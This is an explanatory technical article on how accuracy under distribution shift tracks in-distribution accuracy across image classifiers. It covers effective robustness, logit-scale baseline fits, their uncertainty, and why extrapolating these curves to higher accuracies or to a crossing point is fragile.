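# Extrapolating robustness trends across model generations: curve fits and how far to trust them

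## What a robustness trend is and what it is used to predict

A robustness trend is a regular relation, across many machine-learning models, between accuracy on familiar test data and accuracy on somewhat different data. The best-known trends come from image classification, where a model assigns each photograph a label from a fixed list. Researchers plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on the usual test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a changed test set on the vertical axis, and very often the points fall close to a single curve. They can then compare a new model with the curve, or extend the curve past the last point to make predictions about models that nobody has trained yet, which is much riskier.

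*In-distribution accuracy* is the share of correct answers on test data drawn the same way as the reference data, usually a benchmark's standard test set. *Accuracy under shift* is the share of correct answers on test data for the same task that was collected differently or altered. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, or the much smaller CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide.

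*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift *natural* if the test set contains only unmodified images, and *synthetic* if existing images were altered to test robustness. Synthetic shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples, which are small pixel changes computed to make a model err. They are precisely defined and easy to produce, since a program can apply them to any image. Natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a second attempt at collecting the ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which consist of video frames. Nobody can specify exactly how these images differ from ImageNet's, but the same is true of most changes that a classifier encounters in use.

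A model with *ideal robustness* has equal accuracy on both test sets, so its point lies on the diagonal y = x. This ideal makes sense only if the shifted test set is fair, because wrong labels or unrecognisable pictures would lower even a perfect classifier's accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore chose natural test sets whose labels people had checked, and compared accuracies only over classes that both test sets share. They also cite an experiment in which humans did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so at least for that pair, the accuracy gap seems to come from the models and not from a test that is harder for everyone.

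### Why accuracy under shift is not yet robustness

Accuracy under shift can be a misleading measure of robustness when used alone. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% under shift, while the second has 90% and 76%. The second model ranks higher by accuracy under shift, although it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

The model with 76% is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on the shifted data. But its one-point lead is no evidence that its makers found a way to resist the shift, because its in-distribution accuracy was already ten points higher and better classifiers tend to do better on nearly every test set. In-distribution accuracy is a confounder here, so higher accuracy under shift that a paper reports as a gain in robustness may only reflect a generally better model.

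Comparing the drops, 5 points against 14, is not enough either, because the expected drop depends on the model's in-distribution accuracy. To judge a drop, one needs to know the drop for ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy. Researchers learned this relationship more or less by accident.

### How the trend came to light

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found this trend while investigating a different problem. By 2018 the field had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same few test sets, and the winners might have owed part of their success to quirks of those images. To check this, the researchers built a new test set of about 2,000 images, described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search keyword in Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They then picked new images from that collection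 in the same keyword proportions, following the original labelling instructions, and ran no classifier on them until the set was complete.

All 30 models did worse on the new images. Widely used VGG and ResNet networks fell from about 93% to about 85% accuracy, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line with a slope of about 1.62 described the relation between old and new accuracy well, so each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point and a half on the new one. This suggests that researchers had not been fitting their models to the old test images, since the newest models should then have gained little or nothing on the new ones.

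A year later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, widened the CIFAR-10 comparison and repeated the exercise for ImageNet. For the latter they gathered 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers to select the suitable ones, as the makers of ImageNet had done. Their fitted lines, with accuracies in per cent, were

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
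- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with 95% intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19 for the two slopes. The order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and kept its rank, and the leader on the old images, which fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, came third on the new ones.

These numbers also show why the raw drop in accuracy is misleading. On CIFAR-10, a simple model with 85.6% accuracy lost 12.5 points, while the best model, with 98.4%, lost only 2.9. Both are close to the trend line, so the best model's smaller loss is about what the trend predicts at its accuracy.

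Recht and colleagues also assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr images. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had picked the images as examples of their class. Models lost 11.8 points on average on the version closest to the original in how often images were picked, and 3.2 on a version with a stricter threshold. On a version made of the most frequently picked images, they gained 2.1. All three versions gave a good linear fit. The way people select images therefore strongly affects the line's height but seems to have little effect on its straightness. Whether models fall below the diagonal, and by how much, depends on the pair of test sets as much as on the models.

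Researchers soon found similar lines in other tasks. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) lists handwritten digits, question answering and object detection for self-driving cars. But in *TS-Fault* (2026), a comparison of 21 time-series forecasting models, those more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54), and the third most accurate was the least robust. *TS-Fault* measures robustness by how little a model's error grows, relative to its error on clean data, when the input contains faults. This differs from accuracy under shift, so the result does not directly contradict the image studies, but it is still a reason to plot the points before assuming a line.

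### Effective and relative robustness

Given a trend, one can say what an ordinary model should score under shift and ask whether a particular model does better. Write acc₁(f) for the in-distribution accuracy of a model f, and acc₂(f) for its accuracy under shift. Let β be the *baseline curve*, the fitted function that turns an in-distribution accuracy into the accuracy under shift expected of an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues define the *effective robustness* of f as

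ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

On the plot, ρ is the vertical distance between the model's point and the curve. An ordinary model has ρ close to zero, however accurate it is.

Suppose the two models from the example were ImageNet classifiers and the baseline was the 2019 ImageNet line. At 80% standard accuracy, the line gives 68.6% under shift, so the model with 75% has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. At 90%, the line gives 79.7%, so the model with 76% has an effective robustness of −3.7 points. The first model therefore ranks higher on effective robustness, as it should, despite its lower accuracy under shift.

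A high ρ can still be worthless. Suppose a new training method makes a model worse on both test sets, but less so on the shifted one. Its point moves left and down and ends up above the curve, and yet everyone would be better off with the old model. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*. For a model f′ that someone made by applying a robustness method to a model f, it is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

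the plain change in accuracy under shift. This quantity is no use alone either, since any method that improves a model across the board will raise it. A method has to show a positive ρ and a positive τ before it counts as a useful gain in robustness.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, can raise effective robustness while lowering relative robustness. Taori and colleagues tested variants of one network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, scoring each model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained variants averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness. They were steadier than their low accuracy would suggest, but the network without adversarial training still got more frames right. Some of this accuracy loss persists in later models. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that even the best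 adversarially trained models score 4.6 to 15.1 points below the median ordinary model in standard accuracy, depending on the benchmark track.

### The 2020 testbed

Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether any method at all lifted models off the curve. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which they put at a hundred times the size of earlier comparisons. The conditions covered seven natural shifts and a long list of synthetic ones. The paper sorts the models into 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method and 30 that had substantially more training data than ImageNet provides. (These add up to 194. The model list in the appendix marks 88 models as standard, which would account for the missing ten.)

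The baseline curve was fitted only to the standard models. Including models with special methods or extra data would have pulled the curve towards the models it was meant to help evaluate. The fit is a straight line after a logit transform of both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1.

| Shifted test set | r² of the fit |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single frames) | 0.95 |
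| YTBB-Robust (single frames) | 0.83 |

r² is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy under shift that the line accounts for, so the fit for ImageNetV2 is perfect to two decimals. Taori and colleagues offer two reasons for the looser fit on YTBB-Robust: its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and the video test sets are small. The mismatch looks like the better explanation, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust gave a tighter fit with only 1,109 images, compared with 2,530 for YTBB-Robust.

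Almost nothing raised accuracy on the natural shifts above the curve. Changing the architecture moved models along the curve. Most robustness methods that worked on synthetic shifts did little on natural ones. For the models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. A trend on blurred or noisy images is therefore a poor predictor of the trend on new photographs.

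More training data was the main exception, but its benefit was modest and unreliable. The most accurate model in the testbed, which was trained on an additional 300 million images, dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the curve predicted a drop of 8.6. Another model with access to the same images fell slightly below the curve. A year later, Andreassen and colleagues still called models with more than one point of effective robustness exceedingly rare, with the image-and-text model CLIP as the most notable example.

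All of this describes the models of 2018 to 2020. It established that the trend existed and was hard to escape with the methods of the time, but not that later models would stay on it.

### Describing, scoring and forecasting

Researchers use the baseline curve in three ways, and good evidence for one of them need not be good evidence for another.

A robustness trend may simply describe the models tested, without predicting how later ones will perform. Such a trend means that these models' results on the two test sets lie near a line, and r² is a fair measure of how closely they fit it. For example, *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, which find and name objects in images, reports a roughly linear relation between the detectors' accuracy and their robustness to pixelation.

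A robustness trend can be used to score a new model, which is the purpose of effective robustness. The curve then has to represent how an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have performed under the shift. If the new model's in-distribution accuracy falls within the range of the fitted models, it can be compared with real models on either side. The choice of those models can be disputed (Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline may depend on architecture as well as accuracy), but the comparison does not depend on the curve's shape where there is no data.

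People may also use the trend to forecast how well an ordinary model would do on ImageNetV2 if it reached 95% on ImageNet, or at what in-distribution accuracy the loss under shift would disappear. No fitted model is close to either accuracy, so these forecasts depend on the formula and on the assumption that whatever produced the line will continue to produce it. The r² of 1.00 offers little support for this extrapolation, because it measures agreement with the points used to fit the line.

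Scoring a model can involve unacknowledged extrapolation. The most accurate standard model in the 2020 testbed reached 84.73% on ImageNet. The model with the 300 million additional images reached 88.32%, so its effective robustness of 1.1 points is measured against a part of the curve beyond the accuracy of any standard model. The score of −3.7 for the model at 90% in the worked example above has the same problem, because the 2019 line was fitted to models with at most 83% accuracy. Even a slight bend in the true relation beyond the fitted range would change these scores, and could by itself make a model look robust or fragile.

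Newer models went further into that region within two years. *VanillaBench* gives 91.0% as the best ImageNet accuracy in 2022, about two fifths fewer errors than the best standard model in the testbed made. The 2020 curve can predict the robustness of such a model only if it holds at accuracies well above those used to fit it.

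## Fitting the curve step by step

Fitting a baseline curve takes a table with two accuracies per model and a few lines of code. Errors mostly come from the choice of models and test images, or from extrapolating to accuracies that no fitted model reached, and rarely from the regression itself.

### Choosing the models and matching the classes

Taori and colleagues fitted the curve to standard models only, but deciding which models are standard takes some judgement. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, can be used to improve accuracy or robustness. The model list marks EfficientNets trained with the augmentation methods AutoAugment and RandAugment as standard, but marks a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, as a robustness intervention. The decision hardly matters on ImageNetV2, where the CutMix model lies 1.1 points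 below the curve and the plain ResNet-50 lies 0.8 points below, but it might matter on another test set.

The models also need a wide spread of accuracies, since points bunched around 75% barely constrain the slope. For their CIFAR-10 fit, Andreassen and colleagues added several low-accuracy models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly classical methods. Weak deep networks are also easy to make by training on less data. Taori and colleagues used as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, and the resulting models lost accuracy but stayed near the curve. Weak models extend the curve only at its lower end, though, while forecasts concern the range above the best existing model, where points are hard to add.

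The next step is to make the two test sets comparable. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. If those classes are easier than average, a comparison with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mix the effect of the new photographs with the effect of the easier classes. So the horizontal axis shows accuracy on only the ImageNet test images from those 113 classes. Taori and colleagues did the same for the video test sets, which use 30 and 24 broader categories. They also plotted the results against full ImageNet accuracy to show that the matching does not skew them. Any forecast from a matched plot must specify which accuracy is used. The formula takes accuracy on the 113 classes, which will generally differ from 85% for a model that scores 85% on all of ImageNet.

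### From accuracy to odds and back

The *odds* of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so equal steps on a logit axis multiply the odds by equal factors. Going from 50% to 67% accuracy roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 98% to 99%.

Write x for a model's in-distribution accuracy and y for its accuracy under shift. The fit then takes three steps:

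1. Replace every x and y by its logit.
2. Find the straight line logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b with the smallest sum of squared vertical errors.
3. Transform the line back, so that it gives accuracies again.

For the third step, write the line out as ln(odds(y)) = w · ln(odds(x)) + b and take the exponential of both sides:

odds(y) = e^b · odds(x)^w

and therefore

β(x) = e^b · odds(x)^w / (1 + e^b · odds(x)^w).

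The straight line on logit axes has become a power law in the odds, which is a curve on ordinary axes.

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues give w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, so odds(y) = 0.613 · odds(x)^0.9225. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of 4, and 4 to the power 0.9225 is 3.59. Multiplying by 0.613 gives odds of 2.20, which is an accuracy of 2.20/3.20, or 68.8%, on ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10 and its 2018 replication, the values are w = 0.8318 and b = −0.4736.

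The slope of the curve on ordinary axes is w · y(1 − y) / (x(1 − x)). For the ImageNet fit, the slope is 0.96 at an ImageNet accuracy of 60%, 1.24 at 80% and 1.49 at 90%. An additional point on ImageNet therefore corresponds to less than one point on ImageNetV2 for a weak model and about one and a half for a strong one.

The transform also changes how much each error counts in the regression. A miss of one percentage point of accuracy is an error of about 0.04 on the logit scale for a model at 50%, but about 0.21 for a model at 95%. Because least squares squares the errors, the miss at 95% counts nearly 28 times as much. Learning curves, which plot a model's error against the number of training examples, raise a similar issue. Viering and Loog (2021) point out in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that simple least squares on log values does not find the parameters with the smallest mean squared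 error on the original scale. For robustness trends, the logit weighting has some appeal because it gives the most accurate models more influence on the part of the curve that a forecast extends. But their logits are also the noisiest, because the transform magnifies noise in high accuracies as much as it magnifies misses.

### Raw, probit and logit axes

The logit is not the only option. The early replication studies used raw accuracies and also the probit, which asks how many standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution one must go to have a share p of the distribution below. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a straight line on all three kinds of axes and reported the R² of each fit:

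| Axes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Both transforms clearly give a better linear fit than raw accuracy. On ImageNet, the raw line leaves 1.6% of the variation unexplained, and the logit line leaves 0.4%. The logit and probit fits are much closer to each other, and R² values on different axes measure variation in different units, so a difference of 0.001 is no reason to prefer one. Taori and colleagues also say they chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits in practice. Neither group derives its choice of transform from how classifiers work.

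The choice of scale barely changes the prediction for models inside the fitted range. The next table gives the predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy for several ImageNet accuracies. The raw column uses the 2019 line from Recht and colleagues. Andreassen and colleagues reused the published results of that work for their own fit. The probit column uses a straight probit line chosen to match the logit line at 60% and 80%.

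| ImageNet accuracy | Raw line | Probit line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.4% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| 80% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| 95% | 85.3% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| 99% | 89.7% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 100% |

The best model used in these fits scored 82.9% on ImageNet. Up to that accuracy, the three lines agree to within a percentage point. At 95% ImageNet accuracy, the raw line is five points below the logit line, and at 99% it is eight points below.

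The choice of axes affects the scoring of existing models as well as forecasts. The model trained with 300 million additional images scored about 80.8% on ImageNetV2, which gives it an effective robustness of 1.1 points measured against the logit curve. The raw line predicts 77.8% at the model's ImageNet accuracy, which would make its effective robustness 3 points. Using raw axes would therefore make the benefit of the additional data look about three times as large.

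### What the logit form assumes at 100%

The bottom row of the table comes from the form of the curve, not from the data. As x approaches 100%, odds(x) grows without limit, and so does e^b · odds(x)^w for every b and every positive w, so the curve has to pass through 100% on both axes. The same is true of the probit line. Fitting either one therefore assumes that a perfect model loses nothing under shift. The raw line makes a different assumption, under which a perfect ImageNet model would lose 9.2 points on ImageNetV2. Neither the zero loss nor the 9.2-point loss is evidence about perfect models.

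Even within the logit form, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 shrinks as models improve, but the ratio of their error rates grows. According to the fitted curve, a model's error rate on ImageNetV2 is 1.6 times its error rate on ImageNet at 80% ImageNet accuracy, 1.8 times at 90%, and 2.3 times at 99%. The ratio grows because w is smaller than 1, while the gap in percentage points shrinks because few errors are left on either test set. Anyone who cares more about failures than successes may not want to call this convergence.

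Wrong labels and unrecognisable images can also put the ceiling of a real test set below 100%. Taori and colleagues mention a critic who raised possible label problems in ObjectNet but still found a substantial drop after accounting for them.

To allow for a ceiling c and a guessing level g, one can rescale each accuracy p to (p − g)/(c − g) before taking the logit. Both c and g can differ between the two test sets. Guessing is unimportant on ImageNet, where a random answer is right 0.1% of the time, but random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. The plain logit doesn't correct for this, so a robustness trend that includes models at 27% or 30% on such a test largely reflects guessing.

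The ceiling cannot be estimated from the fit alone, so people have to check the labels. Suppose that wrong labels limited ImageNetV2 accuracy to at most 95%, and that the true relation were logit(y/0.95) = logit(x) − 0.42. Between 56% and 83% on ImageNet, where the fitted models are, this curve stays within 0.3 points of the fitted logit curve, which is less than the sampling error of a single model on 10,000 images. However many models were tested in this range, the results would not distinguish the two curves. But at 99% on ImageNet, the curve with the ceiling predicts 93.6%, while the fitted curve predicts 97.7%.

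### Logistic curves against time, compute or capability

Forecasts of AI progress often use an S-shaped logistic curve, and it is easy to confuse with the baseline curve because both involve the logit. The difference is in the horizontal axis. A baseline curve relates one accuracy to another, and it says nothing about when a model will reach either. A logistic progress curve relates one accuracy to something without an upper limit, such as the release date or the logarithm of training compute:

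score = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here t is the date, k is the steepness, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches half its ceiling, and c is the ceiling. The forecaster can fix c at 100% or estimate it in the regression, but estimating it works only if the data reach the part of the curve that levels off. Estimating it seems more honest, and for learning curves Viering and Loog recommend considering a formula whose error can level off above zero.

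Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is small next to the exponential term, so the formula is close to c · e^(−kt₀) · e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product c · e^(−kt₀), so a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint can give nearly the same early scores. Suppose two equally steep curves have the same product, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 60%. When the first is at 5%, the second is at 4.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the scores up to this date would fit either curve. When the first curve reaches 90%, however, the second is at 56%. Until the scores begin to bend away from exponential growth, a fitted ceiling mostly reflects noise.

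A more recent use of the logistic form avoids dates in the fit altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. C is a number for the model's capability and D is a number for the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α says how quickly scores rise around that point. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps updating with new results.

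Capability in this model is one number per model, and this connects it to the baseline curve. Suppose that two test sets both follow the formula, with slopes α₁ and α₂ and difficulties D₁ and D₂. Then logit(x) = α₁(C − D₁) and logit(y) = α₂(C − D₂). Solving the first equation for C and putting the result into the second gives

logit(y) = (α₂/α₁) · logit(x) + α₂(D₁ − D₂),

which is the straight line on logit axes again, with w = α₂/α₁. So if a single capability number determined all scores through logistic curves, the robustness trend would follow from simple algebra. Ho and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call the single number a simplification, and find, for example, that Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

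Ho and colleagues also fixed the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark, while noting that label errors can hold scores below 100% and guessing can keep them above zero. Fixing the ceiling removes one unknown but does not make up for missing data. Most models still score close to zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, on the flat part of the curve, so they think they have probably overestimated those benchmarks' difficulty.

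As a check, they replaced the S-curve with a straight ramp that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%. The ramp fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve, and did about as well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. The two shapes approach the ceiling very differently, yet more than a thousand scores were not enough to show which is better. A handful of models on one pair of test sets will therefore not be enough to determine the shape of a baseline curve near 100%.

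### Sampling noise

Every accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test images. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.46 points on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 and 1.4 points on the 1,109 images of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Taori and colleagues show this uncertainty in their plots as a 99.5% confidence interval around each point.

Noise in y only scatters the points around the line, but noise in x flattens the line itself. It does so because the models that seem most accurate in-distribution are partly those that were lucky on that test set, and their luck does not carry over to the other one. If V is the variance of the models' true logits on the horizontal axis and E is the variance of the sampling error in those logits, the fitted slope is about V/(V + E) times the true slope.

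On ImageNet, sampling error in measured accuracy has little effect on the fitted slope. The standard test set has 50,000 images, so the slope shrinks by about a tenth of a per cent for models spread over a realistic range of accuracies. Matching the classes increases the shrinkage somewhat, since 113 classes leave only 5,650 images. But on a test with 1,000 questions, where the models are typically within two points of 75%, the slope shrinks by about a third.

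A line that is too flat passes through the middle of the points but runs too low at accuracies above theirs. More accurate models released later will therefore land above the line, and to a forecaster they will appear to have gained robustness even though they follow the true relation. A regression that allows for errors in both variables avoids this. Deming regression is the simplest, and the size of the sampling error it needs can be estimated from the number of test questions.

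A second kind of sampling noise doesn't show up in a scatter plot because all models are tested on the same images. If the 10,000 images in a shifted test set happen to be slightly harder than average for their source, every point moves down together and the fit looks as tight as before.

### Related models and bootstrap bands

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a regression line assume that the points are independent, but deep networks are not, because many are variants of one design. The full list in Taori and colleagues has dozens of versions of ResNet-50 alone.

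Related models may deviate from the ImageNetV2 curve in the same direction. The plain EfficientNets from B0 to B4, five sizes of the same architecture, are all 0.2 to 0.8 points below it. Five ResNet and ResNeXt variants with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which reweight a network's internal channels, are all 0.1 to 0.5 points above it. However, the larger EfficientNet-B5 is slightly above the curve, and SENet-154, which also uses these blocks, is slightly below. The deviations are also tiny. Still, if related models tend to deviate in the same direction, five of them provide less evidence than five independent models.

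This is most worrying at the upper end of the curve, where the extrapolation begins, because the evidence there comes from models of almost the same design. The three most accurate standard models are two versions of EfficientNet-B7 and one of EfficientNet-B6, all trained with automatically chosen augmentations.

Taori and colleagues measured the uncertainty of their lines with a *bootstrap*. From a list of n models, they drew n at random with replacement, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They fitted a line to this new list and repeated this 1,000 times. The shaded band in their plots covers the middle 95% of the resulting lines at each accuracy.

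The band shows how much the line depends on which models happened to be in the testbed. It will tend to be too narrow because the procedure draws related models separately. Drawing whole families would help, and drawing the test images at random as well would include the sampling noise that all models share. Neither change would test the shape of the curve, because all 1,000 lines are straight on logit axes and would miss any bend above the last model.

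On ordinary axes, the band is also misleading because it makes the forecast look more certain the further it gets from any data. Each of the 1,000 curves has to pass through 100% on both axes, so the band narrows to a single point there. If the curve is well known around 75% and w is uncertain by 0.02 in either direction, the prediction varies by about 0.3 points either way at 90% and at 95%, but by less than 0.2 at 99% and by almost nothing at 99.9%. The gap between the raw and logit lines at 95% is much larger, at five points, and a bootstrap over models does not capture it.

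### When one line is not enough

A single line cannot describe the trend on ImageNet-A, a set of labelled photographs from the web that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for its 200 classes. For stronger models, each percentage point gained on ImageNet goes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

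The curve bends because of how the images were selected. The selection removed the images that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and weaker networks rarely classify any others correctly, so they get almost none of the remaining images right. Stronger networks get many of those images right, because they were difficult for one model and not necessarily in general.

The weaker models had accuracies near zero and hardly improved, so a line fitted to them would have predicted little further improvement. A similar forecast would have failed for Swag, a test of common-sense inference in text with the same kind of filtering. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, as Taori and colleagues recount, the language model BERT reached 86%.

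The ImageNet-A fit uses two lines on logit axes, one on each side of ResNet-50. This is reasonable because the way the test set was built determines where the bend has to be. If the cause of the bend were unknown, the regression would also have to estimate its position, and a forecaster would not know whether to expect another one.

The switch to two lines bothered one of the NeurIPS reviewers of Taori and colleagues' paper. The reviewer accepted that robustness measures should control for accuracy, but was not confident that a line on logit axes was the best way to do it. The reviewer found it unclear what people should do if the line does not fit some future dataset, and whether they should use a piecewise model there too. Another reviewer called the point valid but defended the method, arguing that the line predicted accuracy very well on every benchmark except ImageNet-A, where the bend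 gave insight into adversarial filtering. This reviewer thought later researchers could be expected to think before fitting a line, and that a test set on which the line fails might be interesting because it fails.

In their reply, the researchers agreed with the concern. They wrote that the baseline depends on the trend among models without a robustness intervention, and that any regression method that fits those models well can be used. On their datasets, a linear fit on the logit scale, with one or two segments, had worked best.

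This answer works well for scoring a model within the fitted range, but it helps little with forecasting. The logit line, the probit line and the curve with a 95% ceiling all fit the standard models well, but they disagree in the range being forecast.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports effective robustness alongside a ratio that needs no curve fit, the average accuracy on five shifted test sets divided by the accuracy on ImageNet. Both measures led to similar conclusions about the image-and-text model CLIP, while models trained only on ImageNet typically kept less than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets. The ratio requires no assumption about the shape of a curve, but it is confounded by ImageNet accuracy, which effective robustness was meant to correct for. On the fitted ImageNetV2 curve, an ordinary model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 79%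 of that accuracy and one with 80% keeps 86%, so the more accurate model looks more robust than it is.

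## Computing where a model would reach ideal robustness

The *crossing point* is the in-distribution accuracy at which the extended baseline curve meets the diagonal y = x. It is an estimate of how accurate an ordinary model would have to be to lose no accuracy under the shift. Calculating it requires only the slope w and offset b of the fitted line. The result is very unstable, and changing one model's score by a few points can eliminate a crossing at 96.5%.

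### Where the curve meets the diagonal

At the crossing point x*, a model has the same accuracy on both test sets. Putting y = x = x* into the fitted line logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b gives

logit(x*) = w · logit(x*) + b

(1 − w) · logit(x*) = b

logit(x*) = b/(1 − w),

and undoing the logit gives

x* = 1 / (1 + e^(−b/(1 − w))).

The logit of 50% is zero, so b is the logit of the accuracy under shift that the line predicts for a model with 50% in-distribution accuracy. If b is negative, that model scores below 50% on the shifted set and its point lies below the diagonal. What happens at higher accuracies depends on the slope:

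- If w is greater than 1, b/(1 − w) is positive and the curve crosses the diagonal above 50%. Beyond the crossing, the curve predicts that models do better on the shifted images than on familiar ones, which is absurd if equal accuracy is the best one can hope for.
- If w equals 1, the formula divides by zero. The odds of a correct answer under shift are then always the same fraction e^b of the odds on the standard test set, and the curve doesn't reach the diagonal before 100%.
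- If w is less than 1, b/(1 − w) is negative and the only crossing lies below 50%. Every model above it loses accuracy under the shift, until the two accuracies meet at 100%.

Both fits that Andreassen and colleagues published have slopes below 1. For ImageNetV2, w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, so logit(x*) = −6.32 and the crossing is at 0.18%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. For CIFAR-10, the crossing is at 5.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Above these crossings, neither fit predicts that an ordinary model will reach ideal robustness at any accuracy below 100%.

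This is consistent with the slopes of 1.11 and 1.69 that Recht and colleagues reported for the same two shifts, because those are slopes on raw axes. On raw axes, a straight line meets the diagonal at the offset divided by (1 − slope), which is about 184% accuracy for ImageNet and about 105% for CIFAR-10. A raw slope above 1 only means that the gap in percentage points shrinks as models improve. That can happen whether the logit slope is above or below 1, so a raw slope cannot be used in the logit formula.

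Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model of image difficulty that helps to interpret the slope, although they stress that it is no true explanation of the trend. Each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill, and its chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty. Under these assumptions, the classifiers lie on a straight line on probit axes, with

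slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and offset = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1),

where 1 stands for the standard test set and 2 for the shifted one. The offset is negative if the shifted images are harder on average. The slope exceeds 1 only if their difficulty varies less. So in this model, a crossing above 50% needs a shifted set that is harder on average but has fewer extremely hard images. A very skilled classifier really would score higher on such a set, because of the pictures in it and not because of any special resistance to the shift.

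### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we have only two models. Model A scores 60% in-distribution and 40% under shift, and model B scores 80% and 70%. (These numbers are invented. A real fit would use dozens of models.)

The logits of A's accuracies are 0.405 and −0.405, and those of B's are 1.386 and 0.847. The line through the two points has the slope

w = (0.847 + 0.405) / (1.386 − 0.405) = 1.277

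and the offset

b = −0.405 − 1.277 × 0.405 = −0.923.

The crossing is at logit(x*) = −0.923/(1 − 1.277) = 3.33, or odds of 28 to 1, which is 96.5% accuracy. This looks like a useful forecast because a good model might reach that accuracy in a few years.

Now change only model B's accuracy under shift:

| B's accuracy under shift | w | b | Crossing, logit axes | Crossing, raw axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
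| 70% | 1.277 | −0.923 | 96.5% | 100% |
| 66% | 1.090 | −0.847 | 99.99% | 127% |
| 64% | 1.000 | −0.811 | none | 160% |
| 63% | 0.956 | −0.793 | none above 50% | 193% |

With 66% instead of 70%, the crossing moves from 28 correct answers per error to about 12,700. A model that accurate would average fewer than one error on a test set of 10,000 images, so nobody could use a test set of that size to confirm that the model had reached the crossing. With 64%, the slope is exactly 1 and there is no crossing. With 63%, the crossing falls to an accuracy of about 1.5 in 100 million.

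The raw axes give quite different answers. A straight line through A and the original B reaches the diagonal at exactly 100%. In the other rows, the line would only reach the diagonal past 100%, where there are no models.

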